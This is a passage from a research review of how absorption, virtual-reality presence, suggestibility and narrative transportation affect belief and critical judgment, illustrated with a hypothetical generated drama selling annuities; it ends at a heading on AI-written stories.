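The studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the samples are small and the estimates are imprecise. A true correlation of 0.1 would be consistent with all three 95% confidence intervals, which run from about −0.28 to 0.21 for Murray and colleagues, from 0.01 to 0.63 for Sas and O'Hare, and from −0.59 to 0.18 for Phillips and colleagues.

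If the difference is real, equipment might explain it. Sas suggests that a headset makes most people feel present, while desktop users have to rely more on their own imagination. This would matter for generated media, which most people watch on phones and laptops. But the headset in Murray and colleagues' study did not make everyone feel present. Presence scores ranged from 0 to 6, with an average of 2, and dissociation did predict them. Rosa Baños and colleagues also used a headset, and in 1999 they found a positive correlation between absorption and presence.

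Murray and colleagues blame that earlier result on its single-question measure of presence. This is only partly convincing, because a noisy measure usually hides a correlation instead of creating one. Their better objection is that Baños and colleagues tested fourteen variables from one short questionnaire, which makes a few chance results likely. Murray and colleagues' own scoring is also crude. They counted how many of six answers were a 6 or 7 out of 7, so a person who answered 5 to everything scored zero.

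The task may matter too. Searching for a statue in an empty city gives people little to become absorbed in, and trait absorption seems to add more to presence when a virtual environment is emotionally involving. A good drama might therefore produce a stronger correlation than any of these tasks.

The correlation between dissociation and presence is no more secure. At 0.403, it accounts for about 16% of the variation in presence, which is a lot for a personality questionnaire, but it may not hold up in larger samples. Absorption itself had almost no direct correlation with presence in Murray and colleagues' data. They argue that it still deserves attention because it correlates with dissociation (r = 0.371), which correlates with presence, but two variables can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other.

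Reviews lean towards a positive link between absorption and presence. Sacau, Laarni and Hartmann, in *Influence of individual factors on presence*, conclude that absorption influences presence but that the evidence on personal factors is very limited. Wiepke and Heinemann (2024), in *A systematic literature review on user factors*, examined 33 articles and list absorption among the best-supported correlates of presence. Their review is not a meta-analysis, so it gives no average correlation, and no other source seems to give one.

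Two papers with larger samples offer indirect evidence. Lui, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sense of Being There*, studied 514 people in stressful virtual reality simulations. Presence had a small association with conscientiousness and little or none with the other four main personality traits, including openness to experience, the trait most closely related to absorption. *Who becomes immersed and how?*, a preprint combining six studies with 718 people, found that openness was the only consistent predictor of "immersive tendencies" (r = 0.25), meaning how readily people say they get involved in films, games and other activities. But in Murray and colleagues' study, scores on the same kind of questionnaire barely correlated with presence (r = 0.052), so people who say they are easily immersed don't necessarily feel more present in a headset.

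A small positive correlation between absorption and presence seems most likely. Even if the correlation were 0.2, absorption would account for only 4% of the variation in presence, so absorption scores would give an advertiser little help in choosing viewers who will feel that they are in the harbour.

### What absorption might do to judgment

Absorption could leave viewers too little attention to think of objections, or it could help them follow an argument closely enough to find its flaws. As with distraction, the effect probably depends on whether they attend to the argument or to something else in the drama. A plot about whether the annuity is a swindle would give absorbed viewers good reason to examine the annuity.

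Direct evidence is scarce. In Weibel and Wissmath's role-playing game, players who reported more flow found more of the rubies they were looking for (r = 0.29). This fits the idea that engrossed people do better at a task, but success may also have caused the flow. Phillips and colleagues had people look at a target on the floor, close their eyes and walk to it. People with higher absorption scores underestimated the distance more in an unfamiliar virtual room (r = −0.755). The correlation is strong, but it comes from only 12 people, and misjudging a distance is very different from misjudging an argument. *Absorption (psychology)*, an encyclopedia article, mentions a study in which absorption correlated positively with need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thought). If that is right, easily absorbed people are not generally lazy thinkers, though they might still think less while absorbed.

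None of this research compares absorbed people's responses to strong and weak arguments, so it can't show whether absorption lowers discrimination.

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure absorption in short-video feeds or generated media, and possibly none also test judgment. Researchers still use the 1974 scale with immersive technology. *Effects of Virtual Reality Hypnosis on Pain and Anxiety in Oncology Patients*, for example, describes a pilot study in which patients completed it, among other questionnaires, before a medical procedure. But the scale's statements about media refer to films, television and plays, which hold attention on one thing for an hour or more, while a feed changes subject every few seconds.

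The questionnaires for state absorption have a related problem. The woman who lost half an hour to her video app would probably agree that time flew by, and so would someone leaving a film that he could describe scene by scene. People with similar scores could have very different memories of what they watched, and so differ in how likely they are to recall where a claim came from. Asking her during the session would interrupt the absorption, as some proposed changes to feeds are meant to do. Researchers could instead play an occasional tone and time how quickly she taps the screen, since a slow response suggests she has little attention to spare. They would have to keep the tones rare, because frequent ones would also distract her.

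## Suggestibility in and out of hypnosis

Tellegen and Atkinson described absorption while looking for the kind of person who responds strongly to hypnosis, which gives some reason to suspect that easily engrossed people are also suggestible. Hypnosis researchers use "suggestible" more narrowly than most people do. To them, a suggestion is a statement that an experience or movement will happen by itself, for example that a person's arm is getting lighter and will soon float upwards. Imaginative suggestibility is how readily a person has a suggested experience as if it were real, without hypnosis. Hypnotic suggestibility is the same responsiveness after a hypnotic induction, a short procedure in which people are invited to relax and enter hypnosis.

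Neither kind involves believing a claim about the world. A man whose arm floats up does not usually conclude that it has become lighter. His responsiveness would help the annuity firm only if it were accompanied by something the firm could use, such as a readiness to accept sales claims or a stronger feeling of being in the harbour.

### How researchers test suggestibility

Irving, Nikolova and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between transliminality, hypnotic and imaginative suggestibility, and other personality traits*, tested students in small groups with a modified version of the Carleton University Responsiveness to Suggestion Scale. An audio recording delivers the whole test, so every group hears the same words in the same tone. The hypnotic version starts with an induction that suggests relaxation, pleasant mental images and entering hypnosis. The imaginative version omits the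 induction.

Seven suggestions follow. Two concern movements that seem to happen by themselves, such as a rising arm. In two more, people are told that they can't make a movement and are then challenged to try. The other three concern perception and thought, such as seeing or hearing something that isn't there. Suggestions differ in difficulty. Deeley (2026) notes in *Functional neurological disorder, suggestion and virtual reality* that more people respond to a suggestion that their arm is rigid than to one that they will forget something after hypnosis.

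Each student then fills in a booklet, which produces three scores. The objective score counts the suggestions they passed, from 0 to 7. It still relies on self-report, since they pass the rising-arm suggestion if they estimate that an onlooker would have seen the arm go up at least six inches. The subjective score adds up how strongly they felt each effect, and the involuntariness score adds up how far each response seemed to happen without their doing it. Both range from 0 to 21. Researchers need the involuntariness score because a student could raise an arm deliberately to be polite.

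After the induction, students passed an average of 2.5 of the seven suggestions (standard deviation 1.7) and scored an average of 7.1 out of 21 for how strongly they felt the effects. Most people respond to some suggestions, but few respond to all of them. Adults' scores tend to stay fairly stable over the years.

Hypnotic induction raises suggestibility less than stage shows might lead people to expect. Irving and colleagues tested 243 students with and without an induction, in random order. The induction raised the objective score by about 0.3 standard deviations and the other two scores by about 0.5. (These figures, converted from the paper's t statistics, are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the change across students.) Some students scored lower with the induction than without it.

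### Why people respond

The movement feels involuntary even though the person's own brain and muscles raise the arm. Dissociation theories attribute this to a split within the mind. In the 1970s, Ernest Hilgard proposed that one part of the mind carries out the suggestion while another, which does the reporting, is unaware of it. His best-known evidence was the "hidden observer". Hypnotised people with a hand in icy water said they felt little pain, but when he asked to speak to a hidden part of them, some reported much more. Erik Woody and Kenneth Bowers later proposed that hypnosis weakens deliberate control itself, so that a suggestion can trigger a response more directly.

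Social-cognitive accounts explain hypnotic responses without a split in consciousness. According to Nicholas Spanos and Irving Kirsch, people respond largely because they expect to and are willing to, and they interpret their own actions as things that are happening to them. Spanos found that hidden observers reported more or less pain depending on what the instructions had led people to expect, which is a problem for Hilgard's account.

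Parris and Dienes (2013) describe a way to test whether highly hypnotisable people have a special ability. The test uses the Stroop effect, the delay in naming a word's ink colour when the word spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. If highly hypnotisable people have such an ability, they should be able to reduce this delay in a way that others can't. If they differ only in attitudes, beliefs and expectations, others should do just as well once those differences matter less.

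Other evidence on the dispute is mixed. If dissociation produces the response, people who dissociate often in daily life should be more suggestible, but Irving and colleagues cite earlier correlations of only 0.08 to 0.17. In their own sample, dissociation correlated with involuntariness at 0.24 after an induction, which modestly supports the theory, but the correlation was nearly as large (0.19) without one. Stronger support comes from *Revisiting the domain of suggestion* (Stein, Faerman and colleagues, 2025), which reports that patients with dissociative disorders reliably score high on tests of this kind. The small effect of the induction fits the social-cognitive side better, since it suggests that people can produce most of the response without entering any special state.

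Zoltan Dienes and Peter Lush have proposed a newer idea, phenomenological control. *Can Imagining Actions as Occurring Involuntarily Cause Intentional Behaviour to Feel Involuntary?* defines it as a capacity to intentionally create experiences that misrepresent reality but seem real. For example, many people can make their hands feel like magnets pulling towards each other. *Positive Narrativity Enhances Sense of Agency toward a VR Avatar* (2025) calls this capacity unconscious. The two descriptions are compatible if people intend the response without noticing that they do, which is roughly Dienes's view.

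On this view, the capacity isn't specific to hypnosis. Lush and colleagues adapted a hypnosis scale to measure it without mentioning hypnosis, and they argue that people also use it in ordinary experiments when they can tell what they are supposed to feel. Their main example is the rubber hand illusion, in which a researcher strokes a visible rubber hand and the person's hidden real hand at the same time, and the rubber one starts to feel like the person's own. They reported that more suggestible people had a stronger illusion. But a later reanalysis, summarised in *Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence* (Forster, Karimpur and Fiehler, 2022), found the illusion even in the least suggestible quarter of the sample. Suggestibility may strengthen the illusion, but it can't fully explain it.

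If dissociation accounts are right, and a drama can produce the same kind of split, the man in the fishing town might lose some of his ability to notice what is happening to him. If he is instead exercising phenomenological control, he feels the sea spray because he expects to and is happy to, and this doesn't stop him from rejecting a claim about annuities. The harbourmaster could still exploit his suggestibility indirectly. If she tells him that he will feel calm whenever he thinks about his retirement savings, and he does, he might take the calm as a sign that her annuity is a good one.

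### Suggestible, gullible and obliging people

Meschberger-Annweiler, Ascione and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual reality*, define suggestibility as a tendency to believe and act on messages without critically evaluating information that might contradict them. They studied 156 young women who saw a virtual body as their own, and found that suggestibility helped to explain how personality was related to the illusion. Anyone who applied this definition to results from a hypnosis scale would conclude that people whose arms float in response to a suggestion are uncritical, but a hypnosis scale doesn't test critical evaluation.

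At least five traits are easy to confuse here.

| Trait | What a person high in it tends to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginative suggestibility | Have a suggested experience | Feels cold when a character says that the wind is bitter |
| Interrogative suggestibility | Accept false details in leading questions | Agrees that the harbourmaster's blue coat was red |
| Conformity | Go along with a group | Praises annuities because everyone in the harbour pub does |
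| Gullibility | Believe claims on poor evidence | Believes that an annuity pays 20% a year without risk |
| Openness to persuasion | Change their mind after hearing a message | Thinks better of annuities after hearing a case for them |

Only the last of these is not necessarily a weakness, since a person who changes his mind just for good arguments has high discrimination.

Gisli Gudjonsson, a psychologist and former detective, devised the usual test of interrogative suggestibility with police interviews in mind. People hear a short story, recall what they can and answer 20 questions about it, most of them misleading. The examiner firmly tells them that they have made mistakes, whether or not they have, and asks all the questions again. The score combines the number of misleading questions they gave in to and the number of answers they changed under pressure. Interrogative suggestibility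 matters in court because it reliably predicts false confessions.

Stein and colleagues examined whether people who respond to hypnotists' suggestions also give in to leading questions. Their meta-analysis combined 55 correlations from 18 studies. It separated direct tests, in which people are told openly what they will experience, from indirect tests, in which the suggestion is hidden in a misleading question or a sham procedure. Pairs of direct tests correlated at 0.62 on average, and almost all of these pairs included one test with a hypnotic induction, so people who respond strongly under hypnosis tend to respond strongly to open suggestions in general. Pairs of tests of interrogative suggestibility, which use leading questions, correlated at 0.86. But direct tests correlated with indirect tests at only 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.12), so how someone responds to a hypnotist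 barely predicts whether they will give in to a leading question.

Other findings also suggest that direct and interrogative suggestibility are separate. Interrogative tests mostly measure compliance, which means going along with someone without necessarily believing them, and more intelligent people tend to score lower on them. Direct tests are only weakly related to compliance and unrelated to intelligence. People with dissociative disorders score high on direct tests but about average on interrogative ones, while people with psychosis show the reverse pattern. Only one of the studies included a measure to correct scores for compliance, and only two kept the experimenter unaware of information that might bias the results. Correcting for compliance would probably lower the 0.07 further, because people who oblige a hypnotist might also oblige an interviewer.

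Stein and colleagues compared tests of suggestibility with each other and did not examine conformity, gullibility or persuasion. People who respond to suggestions may therefore be easier to persuade, even though they resist leading questions as well as anyone. Imagery might be one mechanism, since a viewer who vividly feels the harbourmaster's peaceful sleep may find her story more convincing than a viewer who merely hears about it. But the near-zero correlation removes the most obvious reason to assume a link, which is that suggestibility is one general weakness.

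Researchers could test the link directly by measuring people's imaginative suggestibility and then using an apparently unrelated experiment to check whether the more suggestible ones show lower discrimination.

### The correlation with absorption

Absorption correlates with hypnotic suggestibility, though less than its history would suggest. In a 1996 meta-analysis that Irving and colleagues describe, James Council, Irving Kirsch and D. L. Grant estimated the correlation at 0.21 when researchers scored suggestibility by behaviour and at 0.23 to 0.25 when they scored it by what people felt. The estimates fell to 0.12 and 0.09 when people completed the absorption and suggestibility measures in separate contexts.

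The fall probably reflects people's expectations. A student might tick a statement about losing herself in films, meet the same researcher for a hypnosis session an hour later, and guess that imaginative people are supposed to do well. She may then try harder, or expect more and so feel more. The same problem affects research on mental imagery. In *Investigating relationships between trait visual imagery and phenomenological control*, people who said they had no mental images scored lower on phenomenological control if they knew why the researchers had recruited them than if they did not.

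Irving and colleagues tried to avoid this by advertising the personality questionnaires and the suggestibility test as two separate studies with different leaders. Neither advertisement mentioned the other study. They then matched the answers of students who happened to take part in both. Among 127 students, absorption correlated with hypnotic suggestibility at 0.16 for behaviour, 0.20 for strength of feeling and 0.19 for involuntariness. It did not correlate significantly with any of the three scores for imaginative suggestibility.

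These figures are higher than the meta-analysis would predict but consistent with it, because the 95% confidence interval around the 0.20 runs from about 0.03 to 0.36. Irving and colleagues also tried to predict suggestibility from absorption, dissociation, proneness to fantasy and transliminality (a supposed tendency for material to cross easily between unconscious and conscious thought). The questionnaires explained at most 8% of the variation in any suggestibility score.

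The true correlation between absorption and hypnotic suggestibility is probably between 0.1 and 0.2, so absorption accounts for roughly 1 to 4% of the variation in suggestibility. An easily absorbed viewer is only slightly more likely than other viewers to be highly suggestible. The correlation is between lasting traits, so it doesn't show whether becoming engrossed in a particular drama makes a person more suggestible for the next half hour.

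### Do suggestible people feel more present?

Jicol, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Imagine That! Imaginative Suggestibility Affects Presence in Virtual Reality*, had 128 people consult an ancient oracle in virtual reality as part of an educational experience. They measured imaginative suggestibility and tested priming, which means giving people cues intended to increase their sense of presence. Suggestibility was a major factor in how present people felt and in the emotions they reported, but the study found no effect of priming. An experiment of this size could easily miss a small effect, since with two groups of 64 it would detect a standardised mean difference of 0.2 only about one time in five.

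The University of Bath's *Suggestible people feel more present in virtual reality* (2023) adds that the link appeared for three kinds of presence: the feeling that the place is real, that the other characters are real, and that the user is the character whose body they control. An advertiser would care most about the second, since it concerns how real the harbourmaster seems. The university also suggests that a user's imagination may matter at least as much as the quality of the equipment. The experiment gives little support for this, because it tested suggestibility and priming and did not compare better and worse headsets.

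Better graphics might weaken the link. Deeley, who helped to run the oracle experiment, points out that its graphics were rather cartoonish, so users may have imagined what was missing. He proposes testing people with a range of suggestibility scores in more and less realistic versions of the same world. Sas gives a similar explanation for why absorption might matter more on a desktop computer than in a headset. If Deeley is right, suggestibility may matter more for today's generated worlds, with their modest resolution and drifting objects, than for later ones.

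The more serious objection is that suggestible people may report more presence because the wording of the questionnaire suggests that they should. When asked how strongly they felt that they were "there", they can guess that a good virtual world is supposed to make them feel that way. Forster and colleagues tested how easily people can guess the expected answers. In a virtual laboratory, 44 people burst soap bubbles with their feet. Sometimes they couldn't see their virtual body, and sometimes its movements lagged a third of a second behind their own. More than 100 others only watched videos of the task and predicted how they would have felt.

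The people who watched the videos correctly predicted that a visible body and prompt movements would increase presence. On a scale from 0 to 6, they expected a visible body to add 1.3 points, and it added 0.6 for people in the headset. They expected prompt movements to add 1.0, and these added 0.7. Differences between conditions in a presence experiment could therefore come partly from participants giving the answers they think are wanted. But expectations gathered from a video don't fully explain the ratings, because people in the headset rated their presence at about 4.7 overall, far above the 2.8 that the video watchers predicted.

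Forster and colleagues also found that more suggestible people reported a stronger sense of owning the virtual body and being located in it when its movements lagged. They report no such effect on presence. This is weak evidence against Jicol and colleagues' result, because the sample was small and the suggestibility test was different. The test used exercises such as suggesting to people that they would notice a sweet taste. Stein and colleagues tentatively class tests of this kind as indirect.

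In one version of the objection, a suggestible user feels nothing unusual but gives a high rating to please the researcher. This seems unlikely to explain the whole link, because direct tests of suggestibility are only weakly related to compliance. In the other version, the user guesses what the researchers expect and then really has the experience, as the idea of phenomenological control implies. The presence is then genuine, but the experiment partly causes it, and the same person might feel less of it at home, where nobody asks about it.

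The size of the link also matters. In a sample of 128, a correlation of about 0.17 is enough for statistical significance, so a significant link need not be a strong one. Suppose the true correlation between suggestibility and presence is 0.2. People in the most suggestible tenth of the population are on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in suggestibility. Their predicted presence is

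0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35

standard deviations above the mean. About 64% of them would feel more present than the average person, compared with 50% of people in general. Only about 17% of them would be in the top tenth for presence, compared with 10% of everyone. If presence in turn had a correlation of 0.2 with being persuaded, and suggestibility had no other influence, the most suggestible tenth would be just 0.07 standard deviations more persuaded than average. This would give an advertiser a poor return on finding out who is suggestible.

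### Can a headset make people more suggestible?

Even if suggestible people are hard to exploit, immersion might temporarily raise everyone's suggestibility. Hypnosis delivered by headset is the obvious place to look for this, since it combines a virtual environment with spoken suggestions, usually to reduce a patient's pain or anxiety. The cancer pilot study *Effects of Virtual Reality Hypnosis on Pain and Anxiety in Oncology Patients* reports that patients who felt more absorbed during the session also felt more dissociated and more present, and were less anxious afterwards. According to the paper, these correlations are not evidence of a distinct hypnotic induction, though they would be expected if the headset had helped to hypnotise the patients. They may partly reflect general involvement or the patients' expectations.

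Pain relief would not show that immersion raises suggestibility either, because an underwater scene in a headset can reduce pain by distracting the patient from the needle. Researchers would have to measure suggestibility itself. They could randomly assign people to wear a headset or sit in a quiet room, play the Carleton recording to both groups, and compare all three scores. A third group should wear a headset that shows only a plain grey room, because an impressive device could raise people's expectations and so their responses. Deeley thinks that virtual reality could increase response to suggestions by deepening relaxation and focusing attention, and that this might help people who respond weakly to ordinary hypnosis. In September 2026, he still presented it as an approach to investigate, not an established effect.

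The ordinary induction gives a rough idea of how large such an effect might be. It is designed to make people respond to suggestions, and it raised students' scores by 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. A drama about a fishing town has no such purpose and would probably do less. But a generated drama could include an induction. The harbourmaster might ask the man to sit on the sea wall, breathe slowly and listen to the waves, and then tell him how calm he will feel about his savings. He might well feel calmer, but Stein and colleagues' results give little reason to think that he would become worse at judging what she says about fees.

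## Narrative transportation: how involvement in a story changes belief

A harbourmaster in an AI-generated story could sell annuities the way film characters have long sold cigarettes and sports cars, by appearing in a story that people enjoy, probably without hypnotising anyone. In 1993, the psychologist Richard Gerrig suggested the metaphor behind narrative transportation, in which a reader travels into the world of the story, loses touch with parts of the world they left, and comes back slightly changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed this idea into a theory of persuasion and a questionnaire, and most later research uses one or both.

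According to narrative transportation theory, transported readers concentrate on the events of the story. To evaluate the story carefully, they would have to shift their attention to outside knowledge and opinions and test what the story implies against them. A deeply involved reader may therefore fail to recall facts that contradict the story, or may not want to stop and check. If the theory is right, it supports the premise that engrossing media weaken critical evaluation.

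### The murder and the false notes

Green and Brock's main story, "Murder at the Mall", came from the surgeon Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl, Katie, to death at a shopping mall. Nuland was writing about how bodies die and did not argue that malls are dangerous or that psychiatric patients need more supervision, so readers had to draw those conclusions themselves.

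After reading, students completed the Transportation Scale. It has 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", which readers rate from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105. Four of them concern how vividly the reader pictured particular characters. To check that scores depend on the story, Green and Brock rewrote the plot so that Katie gets the giggles when a clown blows bubbles. Readers of this version averaged 62, compared with 74 for readers of the murder story. Scores correlated at only 0.24 with Tellegen's absorption scale, so how easily someone is absorbed in general only weakly predicts how involved they will be in a given story.

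The students also estimated how often stabbings happen, and said whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised, whether the world is just and whether crime pays. Green and Brock compared the more transported half with the less transported half. In the largest of the three experiments with this story (269 students analysed), the more transported half thought violence more common (d = 0.31) and the world less just (d = 0.29; both figures are converted from the reported averages). The difference on psychiatric patients was only about 0.16 and could have been due to chance. This is odd, because other readers had rated the story as more persuasive about psychiatric patients than about any of the other topics. Perhaps the lesson was so obvious that even uninvolved readers drew it.

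People who already see the world as violent might find such a story more gripping. Green and Brock tested this with 50 students and found that beliefs measured weeks earlier did not predict transportation, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest link.

Counting objections proved difficult because, when students listed the thoughts they had while reading, they wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither for nor against any claim. In their second experiment, Green and Brock therefore asked 69 students to go back through the story and circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more transported half circled about 4 on average, compared with about 10.5 for the less transported half.

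This result comes closer to showing weaker evaluation than the belief scores do, but Green and Brock had not planted any errors, so nobody knows how many of the circles were justified. A student who circled 20 passages in a true story may have been nitpicking. Causation could also run the other way, since readers who notice something implausible may lose interest in the story. A stronger test would be to plant ten contradictions in a story, vary how gripping it is, and see whether the gripped readers miss more of them.

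In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock tried to change transportation directly. They used a gentler story, "Two Were Left", in which a starving boy and his dog are stranded on the ice and each refuses to kill the other. About half of the 165 readers had to look for words that would be too hard for a fourth-grader. Their transportation scores averaged 59, compared with 64 for the other readers. They also agreed less with statements about loyalty and friendship (4.65 compared with 4.86 on a seven-point scale). People who had not read the story averaged 4.50.

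Involvement therefore seems to cause some change in belief. But the readers who hunted for words remembered slightly less of the story, and the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant once Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a memory test. The experiment also can't show whether involvement weakens judgment. The tuition-fee experiments showed that distraction removes favourable thoughts as well as objections, so the readers who hunted for words may have missed what was good about the story.

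### Four routes from story to belief

Researchers have proposed several ways transportation could change beliefs. Only one, the idea that transported people raise fewer objections, clearly involves worse evaluation of claims. Green and Brock connect it to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's view that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. A reader absorbed in a murder story has little wish to make that effort. Stories may also attract few objections because they make few explicit claims. For example, it is hard to argue with the harbourmaster when she says that she sleeps well.

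Vivid imagery could make a story feel more like the reader's own experience, which people tend to trust. As with the film about the car in floodwater, whether this misleads them depends on how typical the scene is.

Attachment to characters might help change beliefs because viewers care what a liked character thinks and does. More transported readers rated Katie and her sibling more favourably. But Green and Brock found that this liking explained the link between transportation and beliefs for only one of their four measures, the view that crime doesn't pay. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, review evidence for a related process called identification, in which people temporarily take on a character's goals and point of view. The man in the headset might start to see the annuity as the harbourmaster does and share her relief at having bought it.

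Perceived realism is the remaining candidate. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green (2004) found that readers who were more transported by a story also thought it more realistic. The story involved a gay man and an American college fraternity, and readers who had gay friends or knew about fraternities were more transported. Knowledge can also make a story less absorbing, since Green and Appel suggest that people whose own experience contradicts it may start to read critically. A fisherman's son, for example, might be especially absorbed in the fishing-town drama but become critical if a character ties a knot wrongly.

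Green and Appel also describe newer evidence that transported people do not leave the real world behind as fully as the original theory implied. Attention rises and falls during a film and is most focused at moments of suspense. In one study that tracked people's experience continuously, those who were more transported thought more about themselves and the real world. Such thoughts could include objections, but also memories that make the story more convincing.

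### What the meta-analyses found

*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) combined 132 effects from 76 published and unpublished articles. The table shows how closely transportation was related to what people felt and thought afterwards.

| Outcome | Correlation with transportation |
|---|---|
| Feelings that fit the story | 0.57 |
| Attitudes that fit the story | 0.44 |
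| Intentions that fit the story | 0.31 |
| Beliefs that fit the story | 0.26 |
| Thoughts about the story's characters and events | 0.20 |
| Critical thoughts | −0.20 |

The first four rows concern persuasion and emotion, and the results could be the same even if transported people were judging the stories well. Only the last row concerns critical evaluation. That correlation is weak, and it may arise partly because people criticise stories that bore them. Van Laer and colleagues suggest that people may still read carefully when a story matters to their own lives.

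*Storytelling in the digital era* (van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti, 2019), a follow-up on digital media, examined 138 effects from 64 articles to find when transportation is most closely related to persuasion. The correlation was 0.45 for commercial stories and 0.29 for others, 0.40 for stories by amateurs and 0.29 for those by professionals, and 0.37 for people alone and 0.27 for people in company. These are comparisons between different studies, not experiments, so they can't establish that a sponsored drama watched alone in a headset would be especially persuasive because it is commercial and solitary. Studies of commercial stories may, for example, more often measure how much people like an advert or a brand, and liking is closely tied to enjoyment of the story. Neither this analysis nor the earlier one could settle whether a headset makes a story more persuasive than a flat screen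 does, a question that research on presence addresses more directly.

Correlations with transportation also don't show whether a persuader gains anything by telling a story. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a single story with a single non-narrative message, such as a brochure. Each study measured the effects immediately and again between one day and six months later. Positive figures in this table mean that the story was more persuasive.

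| Outcome | Immediately (d) | Later (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | Not measured | 0.15 |
| Beliefs | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The advantage is small but seems to last. Neither figure for beliefs differs significantly from zero. The harbourmaster may therefore make annuities seem more appealing without convincing anyone that the fees are low, but the estimates for beliefs are imprecise, and the delayed one could plausibly be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.34. Stories do change beliefs, though perhaps no more than brochures do. An earlier meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard, which compared stories with no message, found a correlation of 0.17 between seeing a story and holding beliefs that fit it.

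Oschatz and Marker also tested whether transportation explains stories' persuasive advantage. Stories were more transporting than other messages, but transportation was only slightly related to persuasion. In the immediate measurements, the effect through transportation was 0.01, while the stories' remaining advantage was 0.13. In the later measurements, the effect through transportation was indistinguishable from zero. Oschatz and Marker treat the immediate result as support for the theory, but it suggests that most of the advantage comes from something else. Because the test had low statistical power, the results cast doubt on the theory but don't refute it. Nearly all the studies also concerned health, where the storyteller's position is usually well supported.

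### The same story in three samples

If transportation works by suppressing objections, a story should reliably produce fewer objections than a plain argument. Stories do produce fewer on average. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Chelsea Ratcliff and Ye Sun that found a correlation of −0.13 between story format and counterarguing, with large differences between studies. But Xu and colleagues' own experiments show that this average can be a very poor predictor of a particular case.

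Xu and colleagues wrote two short texts in favour of state spending on childcare. One told the story of Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find good, affordable care. The other made the case without characters or a plot. They gave one text at random to each reader in three groups: American adults chosen to resemble the national population, state legislators, and users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The figures below are standardised mean differences, and positive values mean the story scored higher than the plain argument.

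| | US adults | State legislators | Prolific users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers analysed | 1,747 | 297 | 500 |
| Transportation (d) | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.34 |
| Counterarguing (d) | 0.16 | 0.32 | −0.07 |

Only the Prolific users found the story more transporting than the plain argument. The story didn't significantly reduce counterarguing in any sample, and US adults and legislators counterargued more in response to it. Still, it won more support than the plain argument among US adults who had initially opposed the policies. It can't have done so by reducing objections, because it produced more of them. The story made legislators less willing to advocate for the policies, and Republicans who already opposed the policies seem to account for this result.

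Within every sample, people who reported more counterarguing supported the policies less, with correlations from −0.66 to −0.88. These correlations may not be strong evidence that objections block persuasion, because −0.88 is so close to a perfect correlation that the counterarguing questions may largely have measured disagreement. Xu and colleagues also asked about transportation and counterarguing at the same time, so they could not tell whether one had affected the other.

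Several differences between the samples might explain the results. Legislators were debating childcare at the time and had budgets to consider. The Prolific users took part in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many childcare centres. They also seem to have been more diligent than the US adults. Xu and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a text, which removed about a third of the US adults but only 5% of the Prolific users.

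Much of the research on transportation relies on students and online volunteers, but a company that showed a drama to the general public might get results more like those from the national sample. However, people who choose a drama for entertainment are probably more involved than people who read about childcare in a survey. The experiment also used only one pair of texts of 500 to 700 words, and a good film might produce a more consistent pattern.

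### False facts in fiction

Stories that contain false statements give better evidence of weak evaluation, because a reader who accepts one has clearly made a mistake. In 1991, Gerrig and Deborah Prentice gave students a story about a college student whose friends kidnap him as a prank. The characters made false claims in conversation, such as that mental illness is contagious, and readers became more inclined to believe those claims. Prentice and colleagues later found the same effect for the claim that aerobic exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Readers may not need to be especially engrossed to be affected, since the kidnapping story averaged only 60 on Green and Brock's Transportation Scale, slightly less than the giggling version of "Murder at the Mall".

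Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues had people read short stories in which characters mentioned facts, some correct and some wrong, and then take a general knowledge quiz. Readers picked up both the correct facts and the errors. In 2006, Marsh and Lisa Fazio reported that warning readers about errors beforehand did not help. Readers did somewhat better when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error. Apparently they could catch at least some of the errors but didn't usually look for them.

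This is the clearest evidence in the section that people evaluate stories poorly, but it does not show that they evaluate stories worse than other texts. To test that, researchers would have to put the same errors into a story and an encyclopedia article and check whether readers of the story accept more of them. They should also include true statements, to check whether readers of the story are simply more likely to accept any statement.

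Knowing that a story is fiction does little to protect readers from its influence. Green and Brock told some readers that the murder story was a newspaper report and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In one experiment, they told a third group that it was a doctor's dream. The labels made no consistent difference to transportation or beliefs. Many readers later misremembered which label they had seen, so in the experiment with the boy and his dog, Green and Brock made readers confirm the label before they started. Only 1 of the 84 readers in the fiction group then got it wrong, and the label still made no difference.

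This is reasonable for the story of the boy and his dog, because an invented story can illustrate loyalty as well as a real one. It is harder to defend for the murder story, because a real stabbing is slight evidence of how often stabbings happen and an invented one is no evidence. A careful reader should therefore change their estimate slightly more after reading about a real stabbing. But a single murder should hardly change anyone's estimate of violence across the United States, and these experiments were too small to detect such a small difference.

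Beliefs taken from fiction can also persist. According to Van Laer and colleagues, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found in 2007 that a fictional story's influence grew over time, a pattern called the sleeper effect. Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories over other messages did not grow. Both findings can hold if the effects of other messages sometimes grow too.

### Stories written by AI

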